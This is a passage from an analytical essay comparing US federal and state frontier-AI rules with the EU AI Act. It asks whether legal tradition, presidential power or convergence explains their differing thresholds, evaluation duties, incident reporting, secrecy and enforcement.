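An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it by statute. Congress could do so through the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which the Congressional Research Service still listed as a discussion draft in July. According to De Mooy, the draft combines transparency rules, independent audits and security tests, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If Congress passed those parts, federal law would be closer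 to the EU AI Act than Biden's order was.

No federal override of the three state laws appears to have taken effect by early December 2026. Developers preparing for 1 January therefore have to plan for both New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline.

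## How far legal tradition explains the differences

California and New York have laws for frontier developers that impose general duties, require incident reports and set civil fines. In those respects, the state laws are closer to the AI Act than to Biden's order. This counts against the usual explanation that the order and the Act differ because Americans and Europeans have different legal traditions.

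In the usual account, the EU regulates products before they go on sale. Its single-market laws set general duties, technical standards fill in the details, and precaution is a stated principle. The US government works through existing agencies and security statutes, asks companies to disclose information, and otherwise leaves it to injured people to sue.

Two rival explanations are institutional power and convergence. The first is that the EU's legislature could create general duties and fines, while a president acting alone could not. The second is that officials in Washington and Brussels used similar tools on mostly the same companies, so there may be less to explain than people think.

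### Whether Europe is the more cautious side

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the American model of digital regulation market-driven and the European model rights-driven in *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, an essay drawn from her book *Digital Empires*. She writes that Americans often argue that governments do not understand technology and should leave it alone, while Europeans worry more that technology companies do not understand democracy or fundamental rights.

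Her labels fit the AI Act's concern with discrimination and the hands-off American policy of 2025, but they fit Executive Order 14110 badly. The order required private laboratories to describe how they guard their models, which a government with "uncompromising faith in markets" would not do.

In a reply to reviewers two years after *Digital Empires* came out, Bradford described the US and EU models as under strain. She wrote that the United States was turning to export controls and other state-driven policies, while the EU was "on the verge of losing its own confidence" in its approach and had shelved a planned directive on AI liability. The Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic in 2026 fits this update much better than the label "market-driven". If the two models can change this much in a few years, they do little to explain a particular law.

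The political scientist David Vogel argues in *The Politics of Precaution* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) that American rules on health, safety and the environment were usually stricter than Europe's between 1960 and 1990, for example on car emissions and new drugs. Since about 1990, he argues, the EU's rules have been stricter, for example on genetically modified crops and hormones in beef.

Vogel attributes the shift to public alarm, politicians' preferences, and the criteria officials use to justify a rule. American procedures came to guard against regulating something harmless (a false positive), while the EU's precautionary principle guards against leaving something dangerous unregulated (a false negative).

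The compute thresholds look like a good example of this. The EU set a lower threshold than Biden did and put the burden of proof on the provider, so it will mostly err by regulating models unnecessarily, whereas Biden's order would mostly have erred by missing models it should have covered.

But Vogel's history may be wrong. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, argued that he had generalised from prominent cases. For their own book, *The Reality of Precaution*, they had compared how the two sides regulated a representative sample of 100 risks from 1970 to 2004:

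- In about a third of the cases, the two sides were equally precautionary throughout.
- In about a fifth, one side was ahead the whole time, and the two sides led almost equally often.
- In the rest, relative precaution changed, slightly more often towards Europe.

Only 5% of the 100 risks showed the full reversal that Vogel describes. In *The Reality of Precaution*, a synthesis of the book, Fabry and Garbasso (2014) conclude that claims that Europe is more precautionary rest largely on stereotypes.

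Wiener and colleagues have the stronger case about the general pattern because they draw on a representative sample rather than a set of famous disputes. But their data end in 2004, and an average over 100 risks cannot predict how the EU would treat the next one. *The Reality of Precaution* refutes the idea that Europe is always more cautious but leaves open whether it is more cautious about AI.

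Neither the order nor the AI Act was clearly more precautionary. Wiener and colleagues measure precaution by how early a government acts and how strictly. The order was earlier, but the AI Act was much stricter. The order applied to training runs that companies had only planned, and its reporting began a year and a half before the EU's duties applied.

The dangers each side worries about may explain more than legal tradition does. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, considered five kinds of explanation, including legal systems, risk perceptions and trade protectionism, and found that none fully explained the pattern of precaution. They concluded that how cautious one side is relative to the other depends more on the particular risk than on national regimes. The later book found, for example, that the United States was becoming more precautionary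 about terrorism and Europe about toxic chemicals. An American order about weapons and cyberattacks fits that finding well.

Both books also reject the idea of fixed national cultures of risk. Vogel once argued that countries have distinct "national styles" of regulation, but later found that Europe had adopted much of the style he had called American.

### Why the AI Act is a single-market law

The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power. Its treaties do not mention AI, and the protection of fundamental rights does not give it a power to legislate either. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) explains that the Commission therefore used the most general power available, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. This article lets the EU harmonise national laws so that the single market works.

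The EU could then easily draw on product-safety law, which it has been writing for decades. Under that law, a manufacturer must make sure that its product meets certain requirements before selling it, and usually does the checking itself. The requirements are abstract, so in practice manufacturers use technical standards to work out how to meet them. Article 55 works in much the same way, with the code of practice taking the place of a standard.

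This is the best evidence that legal tradition explains the differences, but that tradition comes in large part from the EU's limited powers. The EU can usually regulate a danger only by treating it as a problem for the market, so it has long experience of regulating that way.

Article 114 has limits too. In a 2000 case on tobacco advertising, the Court of Justice said that the EU could use the article against future obstacles to trade only if those obstacles were likely and the measure was designed to prevent them. The Court also said that the article is no basis for a law whose real purpose is something else, and Marusvić writes in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights* that critics could say the same of the AI Act. The Act's third recital already contains a response to this objection, which is that some member states had explored national rules that could fragment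 the market.

BIS was in a similar position when it had to present safety reports as a study of the defence industry. Officials on both sides wanted to act on dangerous AI but had no legal power written for that purpose, so they used one written for another. The EU's power was more secure, and Parliament and the Council relied on it again for the 2026 amendments, citing it in the opening lines.

Product-safety law also fitted general-purpose models badly. The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their intended purpose, and a model like GPT-4 has no single purpose. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an article written just after the political deal of December 2023, explains that the proposal mostly just required companies that supplied models to cooperate with the companies building on them. It also describes the position the Council agreed on in December 2022, in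 the week after ChatGPT came out, which would have let a model's developer avoid the rules by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

The negotiators looked to newer laws for Chapter V. Its two tiers resemble the Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on the largest online platforms. The provider's right to rebut the presumption resembles a procedure in the Digital Markets Act. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, describe the Act as a whole as a hybrid of product safety and fundamental-rights protection, which can fail if it ignores how differently those two traditions work. The negotiators had several European models to choose from, so legal tradition alone does not explain their choice.

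The EU could easily have chosen much weaker rules. On 18 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper asking for a code of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models. Under this proposal, companies would have faced sanctions only after repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Parliament wanted rules in the law itself and secured them less than three weeks later.

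If the three governments had won, Europe would have had something close to the voluntary commitments that the White House had collected from AI companies that summer, even though its treaties and legal tradition would have been the same. The paper did ask for a European body to oversee AI, so legal tradition may have set a low minimum.

### The order as a statute

The president's limited power is enough to explain several features of the order, without reference to legal tradition. Biden could not create a general duty to reduce risks, a turnover-based fine or a power to withdraw models, because no statute authorized him to. The same limit also explains why Trump could revoke the order in one line.

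Trump faced the same limit. He could not cancel state AI laws, so in December 2025 he ordered lawsuits against them and threatened to deny states with "onerous" AI laws their share of about $21 billion in broadband funding. Both presidents had to use powers and money that Congress had provided for other purposes. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and that much of the federal approach comes from executive policy and existing agencies. Any country whose legislature had not acted would have a rather similar approach.

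It is harder to say what Congress would have written in the order's place. Brookings' *Regulating general-purpose AI* describes a framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed in September 2023. It would have required companies developing general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body, which would have run a licensing system. That is stricter than the AI Act, which does not require a licence. The framework shows what two American legislators were willing to propose, but not what Congress would have passed.

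The state laws are better evidence because they passed. If Congress had followed California and New York, it would have kept the order's threshold and its focus on catastrophic risks, but added duties to manage them and report incidents, with fines that were small by European standards.

Limits on presidential power seem to explain most of the duties missing from the order, but not its narrow range of risks. The Defense Production Act gave Biden a good reason to leave discrimination out of his definition of a dangerous model. California's legislators left it out too, though they had no such reason. American lawmakers seem to see frontier models as a security problem and to deal with discrimination where companies use AI, as Colorado did with a law covering areas such as employment and housing. That is a real difference from the EU's approach, although California may simply have copied the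 order.

Vogel noticed in 2012 that when federal rulemaking stalled, states such as California often adopted rules modelled on the EU's. SB 53 only partly fits this pattern, because its threshold and list of dangers come from the federal government.

Congress's failure to act could itself be counted as American tradition, and this view has some merit. Vogel blames partisan conflict for much of the slowdown in federal regulation, and such conflict is common in AI policy. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, which is hard to reconcile with a general hostility to regulating AI. And if "tradition" covers congressional inaction, ambitious state laws and the sudden withdrawal of Anthropic's models, it is compatible with any outcome.

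### What the two sides had in common

The Brookings comparison dates from spring 2024, just before the EU formally adopted the AI Act. It found that both sides used training compute to pick out models and agreed on the need for documentation, evaluation and cybersecurity. They differed mainly in legal force and in the range of risks they covered.

One of the article's authors worked at the AI Office, and the Commission had the right to review the article for accuracy and sensitive information. This matters little because the article compares two public texts. A bigger problem is that it overstates how far the order and the Act agree on evaluation, since the order did not clearly require companies to test anything. The article was right about the order's weakest point, which was that a later president could undo it "with the stroke of a pen".

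Some of the similarity comes from shared sources. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the EU's threshold partly to a July 2023 research paper that gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of a simple cutoff. The EU's negotiators considered figures from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ before settling on 10²⁵.

At least five of the seven companies that signed the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) also signed the whole EU code of practice later. In October 2023 the G7 governments published a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI, which the United States and the EU both supported. Officials from the US AI Safety Institute and the AI Office met in Washington in July 2024, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). Wiener and colleagues found similar borrowing in older areas of regulation.

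Convergence explains why US and EU officials both asked about compute and red-team tests, but not why a company that skipped those tests risked a fine of 3% of its turnover in the EU and nothing comparable in the United States.

After Trump's order against state AI laws, the Irish lawyer Barry Scannell argued in *The executive order that proved Brussels right?* that Washington had conceded the need for central governance. Trump had complained of a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which was the EU's own argument for having a single law. Scannell also argued that the technology makes centralisation structurally necessary, since AI systems and their effects cross borders.

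This argument has several problems. Scannell himself points out that the EU set a minimum level of protection while Trump wanted a maximum. A government can want one light rule in place of 50 heavy ones without accepting that anybody should supervise AI companies. Scannell was also writing mainly about other parts of the AI Act, such as the rules for high-risk systems that national authorities enforce, rather than the AI Office's supervision of models. A year after Trump signed that order, California's law was still in force and New York's and Illinois's were about to take effect, so the necessity has not been very pressing.

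The events of June 2026 would have made a better argument, because Commerce had no AI statute to use against Anthropic's models and fell back on export controls. This is a good reason to have a law with published conditions and a right of appeal, but a weaker reason to copy the AI Office, because Congress could give the same procedure to an existing agency. Nobody knows yet whether the AI Office would handle such a case better.

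### The design choices one by one

| Design choice | Explanation that fits best | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Power, on both sides | Proof that White House lawyers had a sound, broader statute available and chose not to use it |
| Compute as the measure | Convergence | Records showing that EU negotiators settled on compute independently |
| Height of the threshold | Different aims, with perhaps some influence from tradition | Records showing that both sides meant to cover the same models |
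| Duty to evaluate | Power | A federal statute that requires disclosure but no tests |
| Incident reports | None of the three | A draft of the order with an incident duty that lawyers removed for lack of authority |
| Secrecy | The habits of US security agencies | A decision by the White House to publish its 2026 framework and test results |
| Enforcer | Power in the United States, experience in the EU | A federal statute that gives the job to BIS although Congress was free to create a new regulator |

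The limits of presidential power do not explain why the order's threshold was higher than the EU's, since Biden could have set it at 10²⁵ as easily as 10²⁶. Precaution may have played a part, but the two sides' different aims are a simpler explanation. According to the European Commission, the EU threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models at any given time, whereas Biden's was aimed at the next generation. If the Commission now raises its figure to 10²⁶, the gap will disappear without any change in either side's legal tradition.

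Limits on presidential power are a strong explanation for the difference on evaluation in 2023 and a weaker one in 2026. The German Marshall Fund judged that Trump's June order still "falls far short" of the AI Act, which requires evaluations. Trump had no statute that let him require testing either, but he had said he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. He would probably have left the tests voluntary even with a statute.

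Legal tradition is least able to explain why the order did not require developers to report incidents. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand information, so Biden could have required reports at least of incidents that affected national defence or critical infrastructure. American tradition did not prevent this, since California and New York now require incident reports. Most likely, the order's drafters were focused on what new models might be able to do and gave less thought to incidents that models might already have caused.

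The confidentiality rule that came with the Defense Production Act does not fully explain the secrecy of the BIS survey. The administration has also kept its 2026 framework secret, although that framework does not rest on the Act, and the German Marshall Fund says the test results will be classified. Two presidents who agreed on little else about AI both directed the information to security officials. Such secrecy is not a general American habit, because the states make companies publish their safety frameworks. The contrast with Europe is only partial, since the AI Office keeps most of what it receives confidential.

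In 2023, Biden had little choice but to use existing agencies, an approach that *Comparative Global AI Regulation* presents as characteristically American. He could set up the AI Safety Institute inside one, but he could not give it power to issue fines. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who were not bound by existing statutes, proposed a new regulator.

The EU departed from its usual practice by giving the Commission sole power to enforce Chapter V, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. National authorities normally enforce product-safety law, and they enforce most of the AI Act. The official reason for the exception, given in the European Commission's *Recital 162*, is to make the best use of centralised expertise. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares the AI Office's powers with those the Commission uses in competition cases and under the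 Digital Services Act. It also points out that central enforcement avoids a problem with the EU's data protection law, which 27 national authorities have enforced slowly and unevenly.
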